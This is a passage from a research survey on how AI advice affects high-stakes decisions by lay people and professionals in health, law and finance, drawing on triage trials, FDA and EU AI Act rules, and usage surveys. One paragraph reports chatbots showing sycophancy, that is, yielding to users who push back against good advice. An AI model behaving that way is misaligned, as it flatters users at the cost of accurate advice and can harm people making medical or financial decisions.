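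The self-reported diagnoses also add uncertainty. Only 1,228 participants, about 9%, reported one. Some may have misremembered what the doctor said, and the doctor may have been wrong. Others already had a diagnosis when they opened the app and may have described their symptoms with it in mind. Still, the result does not seem limited to Fitbit users, since accuracy was 73% among 1,509 people from a general survey panel, compared with 78% in the main study.

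SymptomAI's results are compatible with those of Bean and colleagues because the two studies measured different things. Google's researchers scored the system's list and did not test what users decided after reading it. The list was right in 72% to 78% of interviews, not far above the 66% to 73% of conversations in which the older chatbots mentioned a relevant condition. In the British trial, users then left at least about half of those correct suggestions out of their final answers. A list that includes both a pulled muscle and a heart attack may be accurate, but the user still has to decide whether to call an ambulance. A trial could test such decisions by giving people the interviewing version and recording where they sought care.

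### A test of ChatGPT Health without lay users

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a tool that answers the public's health questions, in January 2026. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes its first independent safety test, conducted by Ashwin Ramaswamy and co-authors. Triage means deciding how urgently someone needs care. The researchers wrote 60 scenarios, and three physicians agreed on the right level of urgency for each. The researchers then submitted each scenario in 16 variants, changing details such as the patient's race or whether the patient had insurance.

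ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than needed in 51.6% of the emergency scenarios. According to Hua and colleagues, it also recommended too much care in 64.8% of cases that the patient could have managed at home. In one asthma scenario, it identified early signs of respiratory failure but still advised waiting. Its alerts for a suicide crisis line sometimes appeared in lower-risk scenarios but not when the user described a specific plan for self-harm.

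In one variation, the message said that family or friends had played down the symptoms, as happens with real users. The advice in borderline cases was then much more likely to change, mostly towards less urgent care. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* reports an odds ratio of 11.7, with a wide 95% interval of 3.7 to 36.6. A lay user who repeats a relative's reassurance could therefore get worse advice even after reporting every symptom.

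Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that the 51.6% figure comes from only four of the 60 scenarios, those where the emergency department was the sole right answer. The four scenarios covered two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood), each with and without test results. Each scenario had 16 variants, giving 64 responses, of which 33 were wrong. We can learn a lot from 16 versions of one asthma case about how wording affects the advice for that case, but very little about emergencies in general. In the basic version of each scenario, without the added details, ChatGPT Health was wrong on one of the four.

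The test also required the AI to answer in an unusual way. The instructions were to reply with a single letter from A to D, ask no clarifying questions and use only the information in the message. Fraile Navarro and colleagues varied the format when they ran the basic versions of all 60 scenarios through six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

| Format | Under-triage in the four emergencies | Acceptable answers, all 60 scenarios |
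|---|---|---|
| Original exam-style prompt | 17% | 81.8% |
| Message in a patient's words, free answer | 50% | 78.7% |
| Message in a patient's words, one-letter answer | 21% | 84.4% |

The under-triage rate tripled when the models could answer freely, which is a more natural format. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, free answers made the models look better. On an asthma case, three models chose the emergency option in 0% to 24% of trials when they had to answer with a letter, but recommended emergency care in every trial when they answered in their own words.

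Much of the 50% comes from how the scorers matched free-text answers to lettered options. Every free-text answer that counted as under-triage told the patient to get care the same day. The scorers recorded this as "within 24–48 hours" because the only more urgent option was to go to the emergency department now. In 60% of the free-text answers, the model's advice to seek more urgent care depended on something the patient was to check or report. A chatbot could follow up on the patient's reply, but the test ended after one message.

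The reply weakens the claim that consumer chatbots miss half of emergencies, but it does not show whether the claim holds for ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in the researchers' region. It also does not show what patients would do with the advice. "Go to hospital if your breathing gets worse" is reasonable advice for someone who can tell when their breathing is dangerously worse. A lay user may not be able to tell, and a scorer who marks the advice as safe is assuming that they can. Scoring the patient's decision would avoid that assumption.

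### Legal self-help

No published trial appears to have tested whether AI helps lay people make better decisions about their own legal problems, though smaller studies cover parts of the process. *LexPilot* (2026) is a rare direct comparison of how people with and without legal training describe a case. Sixteen Chinese undergraduates, half of them law students, read about real civil disputes for two minutes each and then wrote from memory to a legal assistant, as if they were the person suing. Law students included 86.6% of the details that experts considered important, and the others included 68.1%, in messages that were nearly as long. The sample is very small, and people in a real dispute know the story far better than someone who read it for two minutes. They may still not know which details matter most, such as the date on a letter rather than the argument that followed it.

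*Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments with 288 lay people on trust in legal advice. Participants read advice from ChatGPT or a lawyer and said how willing they would be to act on it. According to the researchers' summary, published by Stuff, people who did not know the source were more willing to act on ChatGPT's advice, and people who knew it were equally willing to act on either. ChatGPT used more complex language, which may have made its answers seem more expert. In the third experiment, people could tell the two kinds of text apart better than chance, so the preference did not depend entirely on mistaking ChatGPT for a lawyer.

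The experiments measured how willing people said they were to follow advice. This is at most a rough guide to k and r because it does not depend on whether the advice was right. A tenant who is equally willing to follow a lawyer and a chatbot is safe only if both give equally good advice on the facts the tenant supplies. An earlier public experiment in the Czech Republic came closer to real use. According to *LLMs & Legal Aid* (2025), 1,252 people sent 3,847 queries to GPT-4 through a legal counselling centre in 2023, but the paper analysed the questions, not the accuracy of the answers.

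Better evidence may come from the courts. Stanford University (2026) reports that its researchers are running a randomised trial of redesigned eviction notices with text-message reminders and free online access to court documents. They are also piloting two AI tools. One directs people to suitable legal help based on their answers to questions about their case. The other helps court staff spot legal errors before a tenant or debtor loses by default, which protects lay people without requiring them to describe or judge anything.

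Until results from such trials are available, court records give only indirect evidence. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found that people without lawyers accounted for 16.8% of American federal civil cases (excluding those brought by prisoners) in the 2025 financial year, up from a long-term average of 11%. Outcomes for these litigants did not clearly improve. MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* reports that judges dismissed about 60% of their cases before AI tools became common and 63% afterwards, while settlements rose from about 20% to 23%. Self-represented litigants still win fewer than 1% of cases.

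These figures cannot show whether AI helps the people who use it. If AI leads people with weak claims to sue, dismissals could rise even while it improves everyone's chances. Many litigants also may not use AI. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, which objects to attributing the whole trend to AI, quotes the study's estimate that AI-generated text in these filings had reached 18% by early 2026. If 18% of litigants used AI and it cut their risk of dismissal by 10 percentage points, the overall rate would fall by less than two points, and other changes could easily hide that drop.

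### Savings and investment

Finance has a closer equivalent to the medical trials. In spring 2024, *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asked 400 South Korean employees to divide an imaginary pension balance among eleven products. All of them had workplace pensions in which they choose the investments and bear the risk, so they were more like the target users than ordinary crowdworkers would be. Each person's bonus depended on how their portfolio performed. After making a first choice, they saw either an aggressive portfolio from GPT-4 Turbo or a cautious one from GPT-4o, both produced from the same product information, and could then revise their choice.

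About 81% of people changed their portfolio, nearly all of them towards the recommendation, and they made about half of the suggested change. Overall, 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into people's final choices. At that rate, if one model recommended putting 70% of a pension into risky products and another recommended 20%, savers who happened to use the first would end up with about 18 percentage points more in risky products than savers who used the second.

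The more aggressive advice raised both expected returns and risk, with no detectable effect on the Sharpe ratio, the extra return an investor gets for each unit of risk. A short explanation of the recommendation did not detectably change how far people followed it. People who wrongly believed that their own portfolio was better than the AI's in every respect changed their portfolios as much as other people did, but less of that change was toward the advice.

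The experiment had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the advice improved anyone's choices. It does show a kind of risk that k and r don't capture, because neither portfolio was simply wrong. The right amount of risk depends on the saver's age, income and other savings, which a financial adviser would be expected to ask about, but the AI had based its recommendations only on the products. Interviews like those that made SymptomAI more accurate might help here too, by finding out how large a loss the saver could afford.

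*Money talks* (Patel, Phadnis and colleagues, 2025), a research note from the UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, describes an experiment that compared a chatbot with an ordinary page of questions and answers for people choosing a savings product. Mortgage Solutions' *FCA research finds there are important opportunities with AI* (2025) reports that participants hardly used the chatbot, and that those who did were less likely to choose the right product. Chatbot users may already have been more confused than the others, so the chatbot may not have caused their mistakes. Trying it also made participants more likely to want AI help with future financial decisions, which is another reason not to treat users' enthusiasm as evidence that a tool works.

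Telling people that advice comes from AI may do little to make them cautious. The Ontario Securities Commission gave Canadians an imaginary $20,000 to invest and a suggestion that supposedly came from a human adviser, an AI tool or an adviser using AI. Wealth Professional's *Could AI be your next investment advisor?* reports no significant preference for the human adviser over the AI tool.

Services that manage the portfolio themselves have had better results. Choi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Rossi and Utkus in which automated investment advice improved diversification and returns for the risk taken, with the largest gains among investors whose savings had been least diversified. These services are specialised products, often with a continuing relationship, so they are only loosely comparable to a single answer from a chatbot. They also leave fewer decisions to the customer, which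 removes some of the steps at which lay users in the other trials lost the benefit of good advice, but also removes the customer's chance to catch a mistake.

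## Laws, professional rules and product terms that depend on who the user is

In the United States, software that suggests treatments for heart failure can avoid regulation as a medical device if it is meant for doctors, but not if it is meant for patients. This distinction is based on the assumption that doctors can check the advice and patients cannot, which in the earlier formula means that doctors have a high r. Many rules in law, mental health and finance rest on similar assumptions, as do AI companies' terms for their chatbots.

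### The American exemption for medical software

Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, explains its interpretation of the law in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Software is exempt only if it meets all four conditions below.

| Condition | Can meet it | Does not meet it |
|---|---|---|
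| Does not analyse medical images, or signals or patterns from tests and sensors | A tool that works from a radiologist's written report | A tool that marks suspicious areas on the scan |
| Displays, analyses or prints medical information | A tool that uses a single blood glucose result | A tool that uses a stream of readings from a glucose monitor |
| Supports or gives recommendations to a health professional | A list of asthma drugs for a doctor to consider | An insulin dose calculated for a patient |
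| Lets the professional independently review the basis of the advice, so as not to rely mainly on it | Treatment options shown with the guidelines and patient data behind them | A ranking of depression treatments without the full studies behind it |

FDA defines a health professional as anyone with a licence, registration or certificate to provide health care, which includes practical nurses, dentists and technologists. The definition does not require that person's training to match the task. A dentist, for example, is a health professional but would be close to a lay user of a tool that ranks chemotherapy drugs. FDA partly addresses this in its examples by assuming that the user has enough time and training to assess the studies behind the advice.

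The condition on images applies regardless of the user's expertise, so most of the radiology and dermatology tools in the earlier experiments would count as devices even when specialists use them.

To make independent review possible, FDA recommends that developers state who the tool is for, list the information it uses, and explain in plain language how they built and tested it. The tool should also show what is known about the patient and what is not, such as a missing test result. In one of FDA's examples, a tool trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinics suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It still fails the independent-review condition because the doctor cannot see which facts from the patient's record it used, which mattered most, or whether the training cases resembled the doctor's own patients.

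Such disclosures help a doctor judge whether a tool suits a patient. They are less help in spotting that one recommendation is wrong.

The statute, published on govinfo, also lets the government bring a type of exempt software back under regulation if its use would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. Officials must first consider how likely and how severe the harm would be, who the intended user is, and whether a professional has a reasonable chance to review the advice.

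### What FDA changed in January 2026

FDA's previous guidance (2022) treated software as exempt only if it offered a list of options. The law firm Covington points out that developers seemed to need a list even when only one option made clinical sense. FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules against a tool that gives a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions. A tool that names one antibiotic for a doctor to consider can qualify.

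FDA has not exempted such software, although another law firm's commentary, Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, describes it as exempt. FDA still holds that a single specific recommendation fails the third condition. It has only chosen not to enforce the rules, and could start enforcing them in the future without any change in the law. Covington adds that FDA has not explained how a developer should decide that only one recommendation is appropriate.

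Software for urgent decisions still does not qualify for the exemption, but FDA has changed its reason. In 2022, it said such software did more than support a professional with recommendations. It now reasons mainly that a professional with little time cannot review the basis of the advice. A tool that estimates a patient's long-term risk of a heart attack can therefore be exempt from the device rules, but one that estimates the risk over the next 24 hours cannot. FDA would not apply those rules to a tool that recommends a course of care for chronic back pain, but would apply them if the pain followed an accident. Sepsis alerts also count as devices. FDA does not say exactly when a decision becomes urgent.

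FDA also moved its discussion of automation bias to the condition on independent review. The agency distinguishes following wrong advice from failing to act because the software gave no prompt, and argues that urgency makes automation bias worse. Cooley, which advises developers, objects that doctors make urgent decisions all the time and that FDA's only citation is a 2004 article from an aeronautics institute.

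The experiments described earlier support the concern with much newer evidence, but they also count against FDA's dividing line. Although people need time to review advice and catch its mistakes, time is not enough. The doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes for six cases, and wrong suggestions still lowered their accuracy.

Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, presented the changes as a way to promote innovation in AI. FDA made them without asking for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*). The guidance mentions AI only in passing and does not explain how a chatbot for doctors could meet the conditions.

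### Software for patients

Under the same guidance, software that gives medical recommendations to patients or their caregivers is a device. Not all of it needs approval, because under other policies FDA chooses not to enforce the rules for some low-risk software. Early drafts of the guidance would have extended this leniency to some decision support for patients, but Covington notes that neither the 2022 nor the 2026 version did.

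A product is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. The maker of a symptom checker for patients therefore faces regulatory questions that the maker of a general chatbot may avoid, even though patients can ask either product about chest pain.

In August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It sets no policy, and comments closed on October 19. The paper proposes rating each function of a product on two scales. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, describes the first as running from information that doesn't direct the user, to advice that does, to action under a professional's supervision, to full autonomy. The second is how much harm could result from relying on a wrong output.

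Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a summary by a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, gives examples from the FDA paper's scale of harm. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash rates low, while advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain rates high, even though the software only gives information. A function may rate higher if it is for patients, on the ground that they lack the expertise to check the output. Adding "talk to your doctor" to a firm recommendation would not lower its rating. Sending everyone to the emergency department would also count as a failure.

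These ideas fit the trials with the public better than the 2016 exemption does. FDA would assess whole conversations, since a chat that begins with general information can drift into advice about what to do. It would also test the finished product, not the language model alone. However, one of its proposed methods uses trained actors as patients, and an actor who has studied a case may mention that a headache came on suddenly, which a real patient would forget to say.

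The FDA's discussion paper does not settle which functions are devices, or how much evidence each level of risk would require, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires an organisation using a high-risk system to have a competent person oversee it. Having a trained person make the final decision does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk category.

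*AI Act*, an official European Commission overview, lists high-risk uses that include credit scoring that can deny someone a loan, software that sorts job applications, exam scoring, and AI safety components in robot-assisted surgery. The Commission's *Education and vocational training* adds automated admissions, which may affect a person's ability to earn a living. The Act also lists AI that helps judges research and interpret facts and law. The Act therefore covers all four fields in which Lai and colleagues found high-risk tasks, though much medical AI falls under it through product-safety law.

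The central duty is in the Commission's *Article 26*, which requires organisations to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Overseers need authority so that they can overrule the system when they spot a mistake. The article does not specify whether competence means knowledge of the field or of AI, and an overseer may have only one of the two.

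Article 14 of the Act names automation bias. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, developers must supply high-risk systems in a form that lets overseers understand the systems' limits and stay aware of this bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, criticises the Act for dividing responsibility for the bias asymmetrically between developers and the organisations that use their systems. Awareness also may not be enough, since AI training did not fully protect the doctors in Pakistan.

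An organisation could formally meet the human oversight duty without practising oversight. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that teams asked for proof of human oversight often point to an organisational chart. A chart shows who is responsible, but not whether that person has ever rejected the system's advice.

These duties largely leave out lay users. The Act's definition of a deployer, quoted by the German engineering association VDE, excludes people who use AI in a "personal non-professional activity". A tenant who asks a chatbot about an eviction notice therefore doesn't have to arrange oversight, and Article 26 doesn't require anyone else to do so. The article protects lay people mainly when others use AI to make decisions about them. For example, a bank that uses a high-risk system to help decide on a loan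 must tell the applicant that it is doing so.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Those for uses such as lending, hiring and admissions were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, they will now apply from December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2, 2028. The delay is partly due to late technical standards. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026.

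### Lawyers, therapists and financial firms

Professional rules regulate the expert, whatever tool the expert uses. In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the American Bar Association advised that lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what an AI tool can and cannot do. They must also verify its output to a degree that depends on the tool and the task, and they remain responsible for the result. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm after they cited cases that ChatGPT had invented and stood by them when challenged.

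People without lawyers have a similar duty in American federal courts. When they sign a filing, they certify, as a lawyer would, that its legal claims have a proper basis, after an inquiry that is reasonable in the circumstances. A court can allow for their lack of training, but they must still check claims that may take a lawyer to assess.

Laws against practising without a licence limit what a person or company may offer to the public. Courts applied them to software long before chatbots. In *In re Reynoso* (2007), a federal appeals court held that the seller of an online bankruptcy program had practised law without a licence, partly because the program selected which legal exemptions its customers would claim. A chatbot that drafts a tenant's defence to an eviction makes similar choices.

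Texas, by contrast, allows such software as long as it clearly states that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice. The legislature made this change after a federal court banned the program Quicken Family Lawyer there in 1999. Neither approach depends on the quality of the software's advice. The Federal Trade Commission came closer to addressing quality in its case against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer". The commission alleged in 2024 that the company had never tested whether the product performed as well as a human lawyer, and DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000.

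Several American states have passed laws on AI and therapy. Illinois banned AI therapy for the public in August 2025, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed therapists there may use AI for administrative work and, with conditions, for tasks such as keeping records. They must review and approve any treatment plan that AI generates, and may not let it conduct therapeutic conversations with clients. California has a narrower law that bars AI products from implying that they hold a health care licence. This may reduce misplaced trust, but it does not restrict the advice these products give.

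The European Securities and Markets Authority, which helps supervise the EU's financial markets, treats firms and the public differently when they use AI. In a May 2024 statement, it told investment firms, which have a duty to their clients, that management remains responsible for decisions made with AI, including when staff use a public chatbot without permission. For ordinary investors, it published only a warning, in March 2025, that public AI tools can be wrong and that no financial regulator supervises them.

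### AI developers' usage policies

AI companies set their own rules, and the wording changes often. Anthropic's usage policy that took effect in September 2025 treats law, health care, finance, insurance, employment, housing and academic admissions as high-risk. When a business uses Claude to give the public advice in these fields, a qualified professional must review the output first, and the business must disclose that it used AI. Anthropic said these requirements do not cover dealings between businesses. It may assume that business customers can check the advice themselves, though a small shop is less likely to be able to do so than a hospital.

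OpenAI's October 2025 policy applies to all its products and prohibits tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". It also prohibits automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as education, credit and medicine without human review. Google's December 2024 policy requires human supervision when AI makes decisions that could seriously harm someone's rights in fields such as health care, finance and law, but it does not require the supervisor to be a professional.

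These policies suit companies that build products on a model much better than they suit people asking about their own problems. When someone asks ChatGPT about a rash, no professional reviews the answer unless the user finds one. OpenAI nevertheless offers ChatGPT Health to the public. It says the product is designed to support medical care and is not intended for diagnosis or treatment, but a user deciding whether to go to hospital may not notice the distinction.

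### Rules about who takes part in tests

Product regulation also affects who takes part in studies. FDA's 2016 guidance on human factors, meaning how people use a device and what goes wrong, asks manufacturers to test with people who represent the intended users, so doctors should not stand in for patients when a device is meant for patients. If a device has distinct groups of users, such as nurses and patients, FDA recommends testing at least 15 people from each. Participants should not be company employees, and any training they receive should resemble what real users would get.

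The number 15 comes from research on ordinary software, in which random groups of that size found at least 90% of the known usability problems. A group of 15 is too small to reveal rare mistakes reliably. If one user in ten would make a particular mistake, the chance of seeing it at least once among 15 people is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or 79%. If one in fifty would make it, the chance is 26%. To measure r, the test must also include some wrong advice.

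Exempt software does not have to complete this process. FDA says only that developers may sometimes need usability tests to show that professionals can review the advice independently. A tool can therefore avoid regulation because doctors are expected to catch its mistakes, even if no one has measured whether they do.

DECIDE-AI, by Vasey and colleagues (2022), is a reporting guideline for early, small-scale studies of AI decision support with real patients. It has 17 AI-specific items and ten general ones. Under the guideline, researchers should report how they recruited both users and patients, what experience the users had, how the users learned to use the tool, and how often they followed its advice. With those details, a reader can judge whether the result would hold for another hospital's staff. But the guideline covers only reporting, so a study can comply fully even if it tests the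 wrong people.

### The argument from expert review

The American exemption, the professional rules and parts of the usage policies share an argument, which has four premises:

1. Wrong advice on the task can do serious harm.
2. A trained professional has the knowledge to recognise wrong advice.
3. The professional will use that knowledge, because they have the time, the information and a reason to check.
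4. The professional answers for the decision, through a licence, an employer or the courts.

The conclusion is that a tool needs less control before it reaches the market if it is for professionals rather than lay users. The EU AI Act recognizes that trained people can catch mistakes but still imposes controls on the system.

The earlier formula gives a rough idea of how much less control the argument supports. The share of cases in which wrong advice leads to a wrong decision is (1 − a)(1 − r). With the invented values of r from before, 0.50 for experts and 0.10 for lay users, and a tool that is right 90% of the time, experts make five such mistakes per hundred decisions and lay users make nine. To bring lay users down to five, the tool would have to be right about 94.4% of the time. With the values from the chest X-ray experiment, 0.50 for radiologists and 0.38 for other physicians, the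 other physicians would need a tool that is right 91.9% of the time to match radiologists using one that is right 90% of the time.

So the argument supports a stricter standard for lay users, but it only weakly supports exempting tools for professionals from all prior control. In this example, experts still let half of the tool's mistakes through. Premises 2 and 3 are factual claims, and the trials with professionals show that both are often false. Some mistakes also can't be detected by looking at one patient at a time, however well trained the user is.

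Doctors also object to the fourth premise. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups are lobbying FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these products, arguing that the companies are best equipped to evaluate them. This argument is persuasive about a tool's general accuracy, which no single doctor can measure, but less so about an individual case, where the doctor may know something that the developer could not. The law could hold developers responsible for how often the tool is wrong and doctors for ignoring clear signs that it is wrong about a patient.

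The objection about access is that many people have no professional to turn to. Without an AI tool, many patients and tenants would search the web, ask a relative or do nothing, but strict rules are based on the assumption that they would see a doctor or lawyer. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) makes a similar argument, warning that badly calibrated rules could delay useful tools that might expand care in underserved communities. The Chamber represents companies that make such tools, but the argument does not depend on its interests.

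One reply is that access to advice does not always help. In the British trial, people with a chatbot did no better than people using their normal sources. Another is that a regulator could, without banning a tool, require its developer to show that lay users decide better with it than with whatever they would otherwise use. This standard is fairer than requiring the tool to match a doctor whom the user cannot see, and it would allow a tool that is worse than a doctor but better than a web search. It would not help someone whose only alternative is a general chatbot that falls outside the rules.

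All of these rules are based on an intended user, a required overseer or a permitted use. A "for health professionals" label can determine a product's legal status, but it does not show whether patients also use the product or whether professionals read the evidence behind its advice before accepting it.

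## Surveys, usage records and case reports: who uses AI for high-stakes decisions

Polls, chat records and court databases give some idea of who uses AI for high-stakes decisions. KFF (2026), an American health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 American adults in February and March 2026 and found that 32% had used AI for health information or advice in the past year. The table shows what people used it for when they asked about physical health.

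| Used AI in the past year to | Share of all adults |
|---|---|
| Look up symptoms or general information about a condition | 27% |
| Explain a medical test, lab result or diagnosis | 19% |
| Understand and compare treatments | 19% |
| Help decide whether to see a doctor or seek care | 16% |

The last row represents roughly 40 million people, most of them presumably without medical training, making a decision that can be high-risk. Chatbots did not improve this decision in the British trial. Among everyone who had used AI for health, 41% said a major reason was wanting to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

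Most of these people also consulted professionals. KFF found that 80% of adults had sought health information from a professional in the past year, and that 58% of those who used AI for physical health later followed up with a provider. About 12% of all adults therefore asked AI about their physical health and did not follow up, compared with 21% of adults under 30. KFF did not ask whether these people needed a doctor, and many probably didn't. The Star's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026) describes an assistant principal in Alabama who works up to 70 hours a week and regularly asks chatbots whether she needs to take time off for an appointment or can just monitor a problem.

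For some users, a doctor was not a realistic alternative. About a fifth of those who used AI for health said the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason, rising to a third among those with household incomes under $40,000. Among users under 30, 38% said they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment, compared with 6% of users aged 50 or over. The margin of error is 6 percentage points for all 458 people in the poll who had used AI for health, and larger for these subgroups.

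In a June follow-up, KFF (2026) found that 29% of adults used AI for health information at least monthly, up from about 17% two years earlier.

Polls capture AI use only if people remember it and recognise it as AI. KFF notes that many search engines now show AI summaries, so some of the 68% who searched online for health information may have used AI without counting it. Question wording also affects the results. In KFF's poll, 69% of people who had used AI for physical health trusted it a great deal or a fair amount to give reliable health information. In a Gallup poll reported by PBS, only about a third of recent users said they strongly or somewhat trusted its accuracy. A gap that large probably comes more from differences in the questions than from differences in the people polled.

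### What people ask chatbots

Chat records don't rely on users remembering what they asked. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analyses conversations that about 639,000 users had with Claude, the company's chatbot, in March and April 2026. In about 6% of the conversations, users asked what they should do about something in their own lives. Of these conversations, 27% concerned health and 11% personal finance. The high-stakes questions covered medication doses, infant care, immigration and credit card debt. Some users said they were asking an AI because they could not reach or afford a professional.

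Many of these questions come outside office hours. Hua and colleagues cite a study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, in which nearly one in five concerned personal symptoms or a condition. Questions about symptoms became more common in the evening and at night. In its June usage report, Anthropic (2026) found that medical questions and requests for investment advice made up a larger share of Claude's use at weekends. Clinics and banks are mostly closed at these times, so people may be using chatbots because they can't reach a professional, though they also have more free time.

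In the study of personal guidance, an automatic grader found sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user, in 18% of conversations where the user had pushed back and in 9% of the others. A lay user who argues against good advice may therefore talk the chatbot out of it. Anthropic used these findings to train its next models, which were less sycophantic when tested on conversations where earlier models had been sycophantic.

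*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* suggests that serious uses are common. It places 12% of conversations in its top tier of stakes and 44% in the next tier down, which covers tasks that affect outsiders, are hard to undo or carry a high cost within an organisation. However, its tiers suit office work better than private decisions. The lowest tier is for reversible tasks that affect only the user, and a classifier could easily place a question about mild chest pain there. This may partly explain the low average stakes rating for personal health questions.

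Usage records seldom show who the user is. A question about a drug dose could come from a nurse, a pharmacy student or a parent. The type of task is also a poor guide to the user's job. When Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 Claude users for its June report, managers made up 23% of respondents but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions, apparently because managers were using Claude for work typical of other jobs.

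The companies also control most of the data. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that the analyses AI labs publish often answer the labs' own questions, while public collections of chats skew towards casual use.

### What professionals use AI for

Lawyers often use the same AI products as the public. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a 2026 industry survey by the software company 8am, which found that most legal professionals use general-purpose AI tools at work. In another survey that summer, 96% of summer associates (law students working temporarily at law firms) said they used AI on the job, up from 80% a year earlier. A tenant and the landlord's lawyer could therefore be using the same chatbot, but the lawyer has the training to check its advice and a professional duty to do so.

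Doctors seem to use AI more for paperwork than for decisions. In the American Medical Association's 2024 survey, 66% of physicians said they used AI in their practice. About 21% used it for billing codes, charts or visit notes, and 12% used it for help with diagnosis. Those figures are two years old and have probably risen, but they show that the number of doctors who use AI is a poor measure of how many high-risk decisions it affects.

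The association's March 2026 survey also found that doctors worried about patients using AI to interpret complicated results without a physician's help, according to Health Tech World's *Third of US adults use AI for health information, survey finds* (2026). In KFF's poll, 28% of people who used AI for health gave as a reason that their test results arrived before they could discuss them with a provider.

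### Whether chatbots lower the typical user's expertise

Hospitals and banks bought earlier decision-support systems for their staff, whereas anyone can open a chatbot. This suggests that the typical user of AI on high-stakes tasks now has less training than before, although chatbots, by definition, don't change the expertise those tasks require.

This is almost certainly true if we count people, since the United States has roughly one million doctors and 40 million adults who used AI to help decide whether to see one. It is much less clear if we count decisions, because if every doctor used AI for ten decisions each working day, they would make over two billion AI-assisted decisions a year, or about 50 for each of those 40 million adults.

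Anthropic's estimates of education offer a weak test of the idea that newer users have less training. An AI classifier estimates how many years of schooling someone would need to understand each prompt. In March, Anthropic (2026) reported that the average fell from 12.2 years in November 2025 to 11.9 in February 2026, as more casual users joined. Over the same period, personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations. Both changes fit this idea. However, coursework also fell from 19% to 12%, partly because of school holidays, so the tasks changed along with the users.

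The same estimates are a poor measure of required expertise. In the June report, requests for guidance took fewer than ten years of schooling to understand, and requests for help with academic papers took more than 16. A ten-year-old can understand the question "Should I go to hospital with this chest pain?", so sorting conversations by reading level would group it with requests for recipes, even though answering it well takes medical training.

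People who had used Claude for at least six months were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation than newer users, and 3 to 4 points more likely after Anthropic accounted for the task and other factors. They may have learned to use it better, or people who got poor results may have stopped using it. Claude itself judged which conversations had succeeded, so it could have counted advice that only sounded right as a success.

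Skilled work still makes up much of the use, even as lay use has grown. Anthropic's January 2026 report found that people used Claude for higher-skill tasks than are typical of the economy. By Claude's own estimates, summarised on Anthropic's research page, it sped up tasks by a factor of 12 when prompts were at college level and 9 when they were at high-school level.

Lay use of AI can grow without lay people taking over decisions from experts. Patients have always decided for themselves whether to see a doctor, and they used to ask a relative or search the web for advice. When they ask AI instead, only the source of advice changes, and the person deciding has as much training as before.

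Court filings offer a better test, because they record whether a person had a lawyer. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) covers about 2.8 million American federal civil cases filed since 2008. After ChatGPT's release, average quarterly filings by people without lawyers rose from 4,152 to 6,423, while filings by people with lawyers fell from 31,654 to 30,637. Even if the entire fall came from people deciding to do without a lawyer, it would account for only 45% of the rise in filings without one. Most of the additional cases therefore probably would not have been filed by a lawyer.

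The study cannot show that AI caused the increase. It looked for signs of AI drafting in two types of case where self-representation had grown most. It estimated that 13.9% of newer complaints written without a court form showed such signs, after subtracting the share of older complaints that the same method would flag. Flagged complaints cited more law, and more of them came from people with no earlier case in the sample. Judges dismissed 61.1% of flagged complaints, compared with 53.6% of the others, and flagged complaints were no more likely to win. AI may have made weak claims look stronger to the people filing them, or people with weak claims may have been more likely to use it.

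Estimates of AI drafting also vary with the method. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints from Santa Clara County, depending on its settings. After calibrating their methods on filings known to contain AI errors, the researchers found signs of AI in more than a third of the 2026 complaints they examined.

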